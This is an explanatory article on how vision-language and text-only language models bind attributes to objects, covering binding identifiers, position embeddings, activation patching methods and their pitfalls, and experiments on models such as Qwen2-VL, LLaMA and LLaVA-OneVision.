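# Binding identifiers and position-based binding in vision-language models

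## How vision-language models process images and how researchers test their inner workings

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. These models caption photographs, answer questions about diagrams and describe scenes with several objects. To describe a scene correctly, a model has to keep track of which attributes belong to which object. Researchers call this binding, and an answer that assigns one object's feature to another contains a binding error. Experiments on text-only language models, and since 2025 on vision-language models, suggest that these networks bind using binding identifiers, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that mark pieces of information as belonging to the same entity, whatever that entity is.

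### The binding problem

Consider an image with a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right. If a network stored only the features "red, blue, square, circle", that list would not be enough to determine the square's colour, because an image of a blue square and a red circle produces the same list. Adding "left" and "right" would not help, because both images have an object on each side and the list still would not record which features belong together.

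A network could avoid the problem by having a separate unit for every combination, such as one for red squares on the left and another for blue squares on the left. Ten colours, ten shapes and ten places would then take a thousand units, compared with thirty if each feature had its own. *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) points to growing evidence that neural networks instead reuse features such as "red" and "square" in new combinations. A network that does this must link the features afresh for each image.

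A model must represent these links in its activations, the numbers it computes for a particular input, because its weights are numbers fixed by training. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) make this point about text in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*. A model can store in its weights that Paris is the capital of France, but if a passage places Alice in France and Bob in Thailand, the model must represent those pairings in its activations. Researchers therefore look for evidence of binding there.

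### From pixels to tokens

Most vision-language models have three parts (Li, Zhao et al., 2025, *Reading Images Like Texts*). A vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector. A connector, or projector, maps these vectors into the space the language model uses for words. The language model backbone then processes the resulting image tokens and the text tokens as one sequence, with the image tokens first.

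Qwen2-VL, a model that several binding experiments use, divides an image into patches 14 pixels wide (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024, *Qwen2-VL*). An image of 224 by 224 pixels therefore has 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 patches. The connector merges each block of two by two patches into one token, which leaves 64 image tokens, and markers for the start and end of the image make 66. Each image token covers 28 by 28 pixels, so a red square 56 pixels wide fills four tokens if it lines up with the grid. No single token stands for the whole square, as a word in a sentence might, so whatever marks the square as one object has to be present on several tokens or somewhere else.

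Every patch in the vision encoder can exchange information with every other patch, but each token in the language model receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. When the image comes before the question, the vectors at the image tokens are therefore the same whatever the question is. The model has to pick out the object relevant to the question while processing the text tokens.

These details vary between models. LLaVA-1.5, another common subject of experiments, connects a CLIP-family encoder to a language model (*Counting Circuits*, 2026) and uses a fixed grid of 24 by 24 patches. Qwen3-VL keeps the three-part design but also adds features from three levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The small version of the newer Qwen3.5 replaces ordinary attention with a linear form that takes less compute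 in 18 of its 24 layers. *ReLoop-UME* (2026) lists this configuration and warns against assuming that the same relative depth does the same job in different models. This applies to binding too, so layer numbers found in Qwen2-VL may not apply to other models.

### The residual stream and attention

At each token position the language model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it:

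new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. The MLP expands each position's vector into a larger set of hidden units, then multiplies these by a matrix called the down-projection to return to the original size.

A layer contains many attention heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices of learned weights to get a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the query at the current position with the key at every position up to that point. The larger the product, the more weight the head gives to that position. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values.

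Suppose the text reads "The colour of the square is". At the last word, an attention head copies from the values of tokens whose keys match its query. If those are the four tokens on the left and their values encode red, the model can answer "red". A binding identifier could guide this matching. If the word "square" and the tokens of the red patch shared a vector, the head could use it to find the right tokens without relying on their colour.

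### Position embeddings

Attention by itself does not account for the order of tokens. If someone shuffled them, each would still have the same query, key and value. Transformers, the family of networks that includes these models, therefore need a built-in code for position. The simplest is an absolute position embedding, in which each place in the grid has a fixed vector that the network adds to the patch there. LLaVA-1.5 uses this method. When Li and colleagues projected its position vectors onto a plane, they could see the rows and columns of the grid.

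Rotary position embeddings, or RoPE, add nothing to the residual stream. They rotate queries and keys instead. In two dimensions one can write a query q and a key k as complex numbers. RoPE turns the query at position m by the angle mθ and the key at position n by nθ, where θ is a constant. The dot product then becomes

Re[ q · k* · exp(i(m − n)θ) ]

where k* is the complex conjugate of k and Re takes the real part. Only the distance m − n remains. Real queries and keys consist of many such pairs of numbers, which turn at different speeds. For images, some pairs turn with the column and others with the row, and the network adds up their contributions.

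If the centre of the red square is in patch column 4 and the centre of the blue circle is in column 12 of the same row, the rotation reflects an offset of eight columns and no rows. Shifting both objects two columns to the right doesn't change that offset, whereas absolute embeddings would change for both. Qwen2-VL uses the two-dimensional form in its encoder. Its language model uses a three-part version with separate numbers for time, height and width. For text tokens, the three numbers are equal.

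A position embedding differs from a binding identifier because it applies to every patch, including blank background, and does not tie a colour to a shape. Rotary embeddings differ even more, since location affects only the comparison of queries and keys. Li and colleagues argue that in an encoder with rotary embeddings, position information has to arise from interactions between the representations of objects. If an experiment finds a vector for "left" in the residual stream of such a model, the network must have computed that vector.

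### Methods that read activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) defines a linear probe's prediction as Wh + b, where h is the activation and W and b are learned in training. For example, researchers could collect the vectors at object tokens from many images, label each "left" or "right", train the probe on some of the images and test it on the rest. High accuracy on the unseen images means that whether an object is on the left or right can be linearly decoded from the vectors.

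Representational similarity analysis compares how similar a model's activations are across runs, without training a classifier. For example, a model might be about to describe a red square on the left in one run, a blue circle on the left in a second, and a red square on the right in a third. The first and second activations should be similar if they encode position, and the first and third if they encode features. With many runs, researchers compute the similarity of every pair of activations, compute the same similarities for a hypothetical code that holds only position or only features, and correlate the two sets. Assouel and colleagues use this method to track position and features from layer to layer.

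### Methods that change activations

Activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention, copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Feng and Steinhardt run the model on a target input and then on a source input, replace one activation in the target run with its counterpart from the source run, and see how the answers change. They also freeze the activations at the other positions of the passage, so that the patch cannot affect the answers indirectly by changing those activations.

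Researchers can count how often a patch flips the model's answer, but this misses partial effects. Assouel and colleagues instead use logits, the raw scores that a model assigns to possible next words. They subtract the original answer's logit from that of the answer the hypothesis predicts, then measure how much this difference grows when they apply the patch. Suppose the original answer, "red", has a logit of 10 and the predicted answer, "blue", has a logit of 6. If the patch changes these to 7 and 9, the difference rises from −4 to +2, giving a score of 6. Cui and colleagues report the average probability that the patched model gives to the predicted answer.

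An additive intervention adds a chosen vector to an activation without replacing it. To get a vector for side, one could average the activations of objects on the right over many images and subtract the same average for objects on the left. If colours and shapes vary freely across the images, their effects cancel. Adding this vector to the tokens of the red square and subtracting it from those of the blue circle should then make the model answer "red" when asked about the object on the right. The test assumes that identifiers combine with content by addition, which Feng and Steinhardt first examined in text. They also repeated their edits with random vectors, which barely changed the answers. Without that control, a change in the answers might mean only that the edit had damaged the activation.

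### Input pairs that separate an identifier from an attribute

A patch that changes the model's answer from "red" to "blue" could have carried over either the colour blue or a pointer to the object on the right, which is blue. Researchers have to design the two inputs so that the results show which one was carried over.

Cui and colleagues patch activations between runs on images of three coloured squares. In a simplified version with two objects, the target run shows a red square and a blue circle and asks for the colour of the left object (red). The source run shows a green square and a black circle and asks for the colour of the right object (black). The patch replaces the target run's residual stream at the last token with the source run's. If the patched vector contains nothing relevant, the answer stays red. If it identifies the right-hand object, later layers retrieve that object's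 colour from the target image, and the answer becomes blue. If it contains the colour itself, the answer becomes black. In Qwen2-VL-7B, across 100 pairs of images, patches in layers 0 to 19 left the answer unchanged, patches in layers 20 to 22 gave the equivalent of blue, and patches from layer 23 on gave the equivalent of black. The model appears to identify the object in question before it retrieves the colour.

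In the two-object version, the questions differ as well as the images, so the model would also answer "blue" if the patched vector carried little more than the word "right". Assouel and colleagues keep the text constant. Their prompt names one object, for instance the red square, and the model must name the other. The two objects swap places in the source image, but both runs give "blue" without patching. A patch that carries the missing object's colour therefore changes nothing. A patch that carries its position transfers "left" into an image where the red square is on the left, so the predicted answer is "red", which neither run produces without patching. Another pair of inputs changes only the missing object's features, so a patch that carries those features should change the answer, while one that carries position should not.

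| Pair of inputs | Answers without a patch (target; source) | Answer if the patch carries a place | Answer if the patch carries a colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| New colours and a new question, after Cui and colleagues | red; black | blue | black |
| Objects trade places, same text, after Assouel and colleagues | blue; blue | red | blue |
| Missing object becomes a green triangle, same places and text, after Assouel and colleagues | blue; green | blue | green |

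None of these pairs can show whether an identifier encodes an object's place ("left") or its order ("first"), because both would lead to the same answers as long as the objects stand in a row and the model numbers them from left to right.

### What the results can establish

Probes and similarity analysis show that an activation contains information, but the model may never use that information. A probe might detect "left" in the background tokens beside the red square even if no later layer uses those tokens. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) cites a case from the language model GPT-2 XL in which activations that correlated strongly with a concept had little or no effect on the model's predictions.

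Patching directly tests whether a model uses a piece of information, but a negative result is weak evidence because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere, or other components may compensate for the change. A positive result can mislead because the edit may put the model into a state that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with activations that fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of a point at the disc's right edge with the vertical coordinate of a point at its top gives a new point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They also found that edited activations departed from natural ones in real networks, including in a replication of Feng and Steinhardt's additive edits. They do not conclude that the original findings are wrong. They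 consider the departure harmless if later layers ignore it, and "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that the model does not otherwise use.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already shown how such a pathway can mislead an experimenter. They study subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. Their example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output. The hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output weights are (0, 2, 1). The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the input to the output. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, changes the hidden values from (1,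 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, exactly what an input of 5 would produce, even though the patch leaves the third unit unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just as John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They looked for a direction that encodes which name came first. Patching along a direction in one MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent. After they removed the part of the direction that the down-projection cancels, the reduction was 13.5 percent, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly increased the preference. Patching along a direction in the residual stream reversed the preference on average, and still did so after a comparable removal. They recommend working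 in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position passes through it, and supporting a successful patch with other evidence.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They apply the removal test to the third unit of the toy network, which carries the signal. Part of that unit's direction also lies where the output weights cancel it. Without that part, the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject the correct answer. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2 percent of the answers, which they read as a failure to find anything, and a preference can shrink by half without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three of this strength would change the answer. They had also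 found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is evidence against the idea that such directions reflect something the model has learned. Still, the reply from Wu and colleagues shows that the removal test cannot settle a case alone. The two groups agree about the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues also located the order of the names, at the same layer.

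It was unclear how often this problem arises in practice until Liu and Chen (2026) tested it in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test sentences, so they knew exactly which edits depended on them. When they used an optimiser to search for a direction that produced the desired answer, it often found one that used the planted pathway. On a pronoun task with the more conspicuous kinds of pathway, 81 to 100 percent of the optimiser's successes relied mainly on the planted pathway. In unmodified models, by contrast, whole-activation patches and additive edits almost never relied on units outside their normal range.

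That is reassuring for the binding experiments above, which copy whole activations or add averaged differences rather than optimise a direction. However, Liu and Chen's check caught at most 2.6 percent of the cases in which every unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was abnormal. Their models also process only text, and the check covers MLP units at the last token but not pathways through attention, where Assouel and colleagues locate the binding mechanism.

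## Binding vectors in text-only language models

Feng and Steinhardt proposed binding identifiers in 2023 to explain how text-only models answer questions about short passages. In an example from their main task, CAPITALS, the passage says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, the model has to link Bob to Thailand, then recall that Thailand's capital is Bangkok. They call the item named in the question (Bob) the entity and the item linked to it (Thailand) the attribute. Their results come from LLaMA-30b unless stated otherwise.

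"How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?" hypothesizes that the model numbers each person-country pair as it reads. The activations at "Alice" and "France" each encode that name and the number 0, and the activations at "Bob" and "Thailand" each encode that name and the number 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose activation also encodes 1.

### Factorizability and position independence

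If the activation at "France" holds only France and the number 0, replacing it with the activation of the first country in another passage, say Japan, should make the model answer "Tokyo" when asked about Alice and leave its answer about Bob unchanged. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability, and LLaMA-30b behaved as expected. When they replaced both Alice and France with the first pair from another passage, the model answered correctly about the new person but spread its probability roughly evenly over the possible answers when asked about Alice. Part of the information about a name was stored at the token after it, so they always replaced that token along with the name.

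Factorizability alone does not show how the model matches a name to a country. The model might choose the country nearest to the name. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt changed the rotation that rotary position embeddings apply, which makes an activation appear to be elsewhere in the text without changing the activation itself. They gradually shifted the positions of the two names until the names had swapped, and did the same with the countries. If the model matched names to countries by position, its answers should have reversed. Moving the names had almost no effect, a result they call position independence.

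Moving the countries slightly raised the probability of whichever country came later, regardless of who the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias, partly because rotary embeddings tend to weaken attention to distant tokens. They correct for it by subtracting the median log probability for answers in the same place from each answer's log probability. The accuracies below include this correction.

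The test for position independence shows only that the model does not rely on token positions when it looks up the answer. The experimenters moved the activations after the model had read the passage in its original order, so the activations could still depend on the order of the pairs.

### The additive model and mean interventions

A network can store an item and a number in the same vector by adding two vectors. Feng and Steinhardt write this as

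activation of entity e in pair k = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

activation of attribute a in pair k = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

where f is a content vector and b is a binding vector. An entity and its attribute may have different binding vectors, so a binding ID is strictly a pair of vectors that later layers treat as a match.

Suppose a text reads "The square is red. The circle is blue", and each activation vector has only two numbers. The table gives invented vectors for the two colour words.

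| Word | Content vector | Binding vector | Activation | Activation after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red (pair 0) | (5, 1) | (1, 0) | (6, 1) | (5, 3) |
| blue (pair 1) | (1, 4) | (0, 2) | (1, 6) | (2, 4) |

An experimenter sees only the activations, but can calculate the difference between the two binding vectors by comparing the same word in first and second place. In a text where red comes second, the activation at "red" is (5, 1) + (0, 2) = (5, 3). Subtracting the activation of red in first place cancels the content and leaves (5, 3) − (6, 1) = (−1, 2). The same subtraction for blue gives (1, 6) − (2, 4) = (−1, 2). Adding (−1, 2) to "red" and subtracting it from "blue" swaps their binding vectors, so that red has the vector of pair 1 and blue has that of pair 0, as in the last column of the table. The word "square" still carries the number 0, so the model should now answer that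 the square is blue.

In a real model the content does not cancel exactly, so Feng and Steinhardt estimated each difference by averaging over 500 samples. They call the edit a mean intervention. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the original passage.

| Edit | Accuracy on the first person | Accuracy on the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' binding vectors | 0% | 3% |
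| Swap the names' binding vectors | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |

Accuracy fell almost to zero after the edit, which means that the model consistently gave the other person's city. If the edit had merely damaged the activations, the model would have guessed between the two countries, and accuracy should have fallen to about 50 percent. Swapping both sets restored the original answers, since each name again shared a number with its own country. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy stayed at 97 percent or higher.

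The model can also reason with an edited link. In a harder version of the task, the question adds facts, for example that the person living in Paris likes tan, and the model must name Alice's favourite colour. The larger LLaMA-65b answered 73 to 79 percent of these questions correctly. Swapping the countries' binding vectors reduced this to 25 to 28 percent, and swapping both sets restored it to 71 to 77 percent.

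### A continuous space of identifiers

Binding identifiers seem to lie in a continuous subspace rather than form a fixed set of separate labels, and the distance between two identifiers seems to determine how well the model can tell them apart. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by giving both pairs in a passage the same identifier, so that the model could only guess. They then added new vectors, made by combining the differences between the identifiers in passages with three pairs. In LLaMA-13b, accuracy stayed near 50 percent when the new vectors for the two pairs were close together and became high when they were far apart. This held even for combinations well outside the region between the original identifiers.

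Random directions do not have this effect. In passages with three pairs, where guessing gives 33 percent, Feng and Steinhardt removed the identifiers and added replacements from several sources:

| Source of the replacement vectors | Accuracy on CAPITALS |
|---|---|
| CAPITALS itself | 88% |
| Passages that list all the names before all the countries | 87% |
| Passages about who likes which food | 80% |
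| Passages about coloured shapes | 71% |
| Short biographies | 47% |
| Random vectors | 31% |
| No replacement | 30% |

Vectors from a text about coloured shapes can thus distinguish person-country pairs, so the identifiers depend little on content. Scores were also high for passages that list the names first, which suggests that an identifier does more than mark words in the same sentence. Scores were lowest for biographies, probably because each biography spans many tokens, while the edit treats an attribute as a single token. Mean interventions worked better in larger models in both the LLaMA and Pythia families.

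Feng and Steinhardt also found a task in which the mechanism did not appear. The model reads two labelled options, for example "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", then a film review, and must answer with the letter that fits. LLaMA-30b could not do this, so they used Tulu-13b, a model trained to follow instructions. They copied activations from a prompt in which the two letters were swapped. Copying only the activations at the end of the word "Negative" and the whitespace after it changed almost all the answers. If those tokens held only the word and the identifier 0, copying them would have changed nothing, because they would have been equivalent in both prompts. The model seems to have stored the letter itself there, which they call direct binding. Models can therefore bind without identifiers when they can store the first item of a pair in the activations of the second.

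### Ordering IDs

In CAPITALS, the first name always goes with the first country, so a number that marks which items belong together cannot be distinguished from one that marks their order. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) examined order directly, using texts that place seven objects in seven boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M, ...") and end with "Box Z contains the". They collected Llama2-7B's activations at the box's letter in this last phrase and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, most clearly layer 8, they found a direction along which the activations were arranged by the box's place in the list. They call this information an ordering ID.

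They then pushed the activation of the first box along this direction:

x* = x + α Bᵀ(Bx + βv)

Here x is the activation, B projects it onto the subspace they found, v is the size of one step, β is the number of steps and α sets the strength of the edit. In one text the objects were coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. One step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", two and three steps both changed it to "map", and four, five and six steps changed it to "string", "watch" and "meat". Dai and colleagues explain that "map" repeats and "coat" is missing because each ordering ID covers a range of values on the direction, so a step can stay within a range or jump over one. On average over many texts, an object's score peaked when the number of steps matched its place in the list.

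Dai and colleagues tested whether the direction encodes the number of boxes that came before or the number of tokens. They put filler such as "I will find out that" in front of the text, which moves every token but leaves the order of the boxes unchanged. The value along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. They also inserted a string of "ah, ah" after the first pair, so that a step in token position would land on an interjection. The edits still moved the answer to the next object. These results are consistent with position independence, because order is part of the activation and moves with it.

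The direction mainly encodes order, which is distinct from binding. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts so that an apple and Box E appeared near each other, without saying that the apple was in the box, the ordering IDs of the two items remained strongly correlated. A model can still use the direction for binding because things that belong together usually have the same place in their lists. The evidence comes only from activations in the final phrase, so it does not show how the model assigns these IDs while reading.

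When an entity has several attributes, a single number is not enough to tell them apart. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts in which Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, they found a subspace in which one coordinate encodes the person's number and another encodes the number of the relation (birthplace or residence). The attributes form a grid, with Berlin in the cell for person 2 and relation 2. Editing activations within this subspace changed which answer the model preferred, while edits in a random subspace had little or no effect.

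The model seems to number each kind of relation when the text introduces it and to keep that number even if the word order later changes. A mapping fitted to texts that shuffled the order of later people's attributes still predicted the numbers in the original texts well (R² of about 0.8). But the coordinates are not fully abstract, since relations with similar meanings also had similar positions in the subspace.

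### Lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct uses identifiers to get from a question to the right token. They found a recurring pattern that they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information, such as an ordering ID. One copy, the address, sits on an earlier token with the payload, which is the information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, sits on a later token. The pointer becomes an attention query and the address a matching key, so attention copies the payload to the later token.

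In their stories, Bob fills an opaque container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds. The experiments point to this sequence:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the tokens for the characters and containers hold their own ordering IDs.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the token for each drink holds copies of the ordering IDs of its character and container, along with the drink's own ordering ID.
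3. The last token of the question receives the ordering IDs of the character and container that the question names. Attention matches them to the copies on the drink and retrieves the drink's ordering ID.
4. The last token holds the drink's ordering ID in layers 34 to 52. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses it to retrieve the word itself.

The main evidence for the last step comes from patching the final token, which means replacing its vector in the original story with the one from a source story. The original story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the correct answer is "coffee". In the source story, Carla comes first and her drink is tea. Patches after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", so by then the vector encoded the word itself. Patches in layers 34 to 52 changed it to "beer", which is not the correct answer to either story. In those layers the vector encoded "the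 first drink", which is beer in the original story.

In another test, Prakash and colleagues replaced the activations of the characters and containers with those from a story in which they appear in the opposite order. They expected the answer to stay the same if the rest of the model could adjust, because the address and the pointer would change together and still match. When they froze the activations of the drinks, only the pointer changed, and the model gave the other drink. They report similar results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Each test used 80 two-character stories that the model already answered correctly, so the results do not show what happens when a model makes mistakes or has to number a longer list.

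### Three ways to retrieve an answer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that order alone explains little of what models do with long lists. They distinguish three routes by which a model can retrieve an answer. In the positional route, the model works out the relevant group's place in the list and retrieves the answer from that place. In the lexical route, it uses a word in the question, such as "Ann", to find the group that contains that word. In the reflexive route, it follows a pointer directly to the answer's token.

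The reflexive route makes sense because a language model's attention only reaches backwards. Suppose the text is "Tim loves tea" and the question is who loves tea. The token "Tim" comes before "tea", so it cannot contain information about tea, and a search for "tea" will not find it. The model can instead copy a pointer to "Tim" forward onto "tea". When the question mentions tea, the model retrieves this pointer and follows it back to "Tim".

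To separate the routes, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the last token between two inputs. In the target text Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source text Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves.

| Route | What the patch carries over | Answer in the target text |
|---|---|---|
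| Positional | the second group | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| No effect | nothing relevant | tea |

The answer "pie" could also mean that the patch carried over the word itself. To test this, they replaced "pie" in the source text with "cod", which does not appear in the target text. Patching the last layer before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod". This result would be expected if the patch held a pointer with nothing to point to. Patching one layer later did produce "cod", because by then the model had retrieved the word.

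With 20 groups, the positional route controlled gemma-2-2b-it's answers when the patch pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but accounted for only about 20 percent of them when it pointed to the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups near the one the patch pointed to, so the positional signal was still present but imprecise. As the list grew from 3 to 20 groups, the positional route became steadily less reliable for the middle groups. Earlier studies that found a purely positional mechanism had often used only two or three groups, which leaves at most one group in the middle.

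In the middle of the list, the model relied mostly on the reflexive route when the answer was the first item in its group and on the lexical route when it was the last. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The 20 percent figure does not measure accuracy, because the patches were designed to make the routes disagree. When the positional route agreed with the lexical or reflexive one, the model consistently gave the answer they shared.

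They then built a formula that predicts the score of the answer in group i:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

The positional term is a bell curve N centered on i_P, the group that the positional route points to, and its width σ depends on where that group is in the list. The lexical and reflexive terms add a fixed amount only to the groups they point to, i_L and i_R respectively. 1{…} equals one when the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise. The weights were fitted to gemma-2-2b-it's answers on one task, and the formula was tested on combinations of groups left out of the fitting.

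Each score measures how similar the predictions are to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 means identical. The full formula scored 0.95. A purely positional account that put all the probability on one group scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. Replacing the bell curve with a single exact position, while keeping all three routes, gave 0.85, and removing the positional term gave about 0.67. The formula describes the mixture well, but its weights come from the same model and task as the test, so the score does not show that one set of weights would fit every model.

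The balance also changes with text length. With 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, positional information almost vanished for the first half of the list, except in the first group, and the lexical route also weakened. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

Attention heads provide separate evidence for the mixture. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) compared query-key pairs that match in order with pairs that do not, and did the same for the word in the question. In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, with nine objects in nine boxes, order usually took up two or three dimensions of a head's queries and keys, and the identity of the word took up nine or ten. Swapping either component between two boxes moved some of the head's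 attention from the correct box to the other one. Swapping both moved most of it, while edits in random subspaces had negligible effect.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied texts in which an entity's attribute changes partway through. In both Gemma and Llama models, they found a small set of attention heads that carry the updated link to the question. The binding information was clear in the queries and keys of the Gemma models but was mainly in the keys of the Llama models.

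### What the accounts predict for images

The objects in an image, such as a red square and a blue circle, have no inherent order. The additive model requires only that their identifiers be far enough apart, but an experimenter who wants to find the vector for a mean intervention must first decide which object in each image is number 0. If the vision-language model numbers objects from left to right and the experimenter sorts them by size, the averages will mix the identifiers and the difference between the averages will shrink towards zero. A failed mean intervention on images would therefore be weak evidence against identifiers.

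Ordering IDs could still exist, because the language model receives the image tokens in a sequence, usually row by row from the top left. Suppose the square is on the left and the circle is on the right but slightly higher. The circle's top patches come first in the sequence, so an ordering ID would number the circle first. If the circle moved below the square, the numbers would switch, but an identifier for left and right would stay the same. If the circle instead moved further right, its location would change but its number would not. The grid that Dai and colleagues found in 2026 shows that text models can use identifiers with two coordinates, though its axes are people and relations rather than rows and columns.

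The lookback account does not specify what a pointer encodes, so a pointer could encode either a location or a number. The account does predict that, at some stage, the last token identifies the object but does not yet hold its colour. Cui and colleagues found such a stage in Qwen2-VL-7B.

If models also mix routes for images, they should rely more on position when objects share features. A model asked for the colour of the only square in an image can find it by shape through the lexical route, but if there are several squares, it also needs the location of the right one. Errors should then be most common when objects that share features are close together, because an imprecise positional signal would also cover neighbouring objects. The reflexive route should matter less, because an object's colour and shape occupy the same patches and neither has to come before the other.

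## Identifiers shared by an object in the image and its description in the text

If a vision-language model uses identifiers for binding, the image patches showing an object and the words describing it should carry matching identifiers. Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi tested this in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding* (2025) by adapting Feng and Steinhardt's text experiments to images. All their results come from one model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

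### The Shapes task

Each image in the Shapes task shows two 3D objects that differ in shape and colour, for example a green sphere and a red cube. According to the text, the green object contains item P and the red object contains item I. The question refers to an object by its shape, as in "Which item does the sphere contain?" To answer "P", the model has to combine the image, which shows that the sphere is green, with the text, which links green to P. The item letters are random, so the model cannot guess them from what it learned in training.

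Saravanan and colleagues hypothesize that the model gives each object a number k, either 0 or 1, and adds a vector for that number to three kinds of activation:

activation of the object's patches = f_O(object) + b_O(k)

activation of the colour word = f_C(colour) + b_C(k)

activation of the item word = f_I(item) + b_I(k)

This is the additive model for text, but with three matching binding vectors per number instead of two. To answer the question, the model finds the patches that show a sphere and then the item with the same number.

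### Several crops of one image

LLaVA-OneVision encodes several crops of an image separately, so the language model backbone receives more than one set of image tokens for the same object. In the 384-by-384-pixel Shapes images, each object appears in two crops and covers 5 by 5 tokens in each. Editing only one crop would leave an unedited copy of the object in the other, so Saravanan and colleagues edited both.

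They also edited a border three tokens wide around the object, because this worked best. This made the edited area 11 by 11 tokens per crop, nearly five times the area of the object. Some of the relevant information may therefore lie in the background. Cui and colleagues later found position information in background tokens in other models. The results below apply to an object together with its surroundings, and do not show that editing the object's own patches alone would be enough.

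### Replacing objects and items

To test factorizability, Saravanan and colleagues ran the model on two images with their texts and saved the activations. In the first run, they replaced the activations of one object's patches with those of the object with the same number in the second run. They left the text activations unchanged and asked the model about all four objects.

In this example, the first run has the green sphere and the red cube, and the second has a yellow cone as object 0. The table shows the average log probabilities of the two items in the first run's text before and after the cone's patches replace the sphere's. P is the first object's item, and I is the second object's.

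| Object in the question | P, before | I, before | P, after | I, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere (original object 0) | −9.29 | −13.59 | −10.99 | −11.27 |
| Cube (object 1) | −14.24 | −9.70 | −14.17 | −9.75 |
| Cone (replacement) | −12.12 | −11.61 | −9.41 | −13.23 |

Before the edit, the model had no strong preference when asked about the cone, which was not in the image. After the edit, it favoured P for the cone by about 46 to 1, compared with 74 to 1 for the sphere before the edit. Its preference when asked about the sphere almost disappeared, and its answers about the cube hardly changed. The absolute probabilities are small (a log probability of −9.29 is about 1 in 11,000 if the logarithm is natural), so the results show how the model ranks the items rather than what it would write.

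Replacing an item's activation worked the same way. When the activation of the second run's first item replaced P's, the log probability of the new item as the answer about the sphere rose from −15.29 to −9.30, while P's fell from −9.29 to −12.77. The answer about the cube again stayed the same.

### Why the colour no longer matters

The text never mentions a yellow object, yet the model assigns P to the yellow cone. According to the binding ID account, this happens because the model had processed the text before the experimenters changed the patches. It had presumably used the colour green to connect the first sentence to the sphere, and the activation at "P" took on the sphere's number, 0. The experimenters then froze that activation. The cone's patches carry the number 0 from their own image, so they match "P" regardless of colour. If the model had processed the text again with the cone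 in the image, no sentence would have described the cone.

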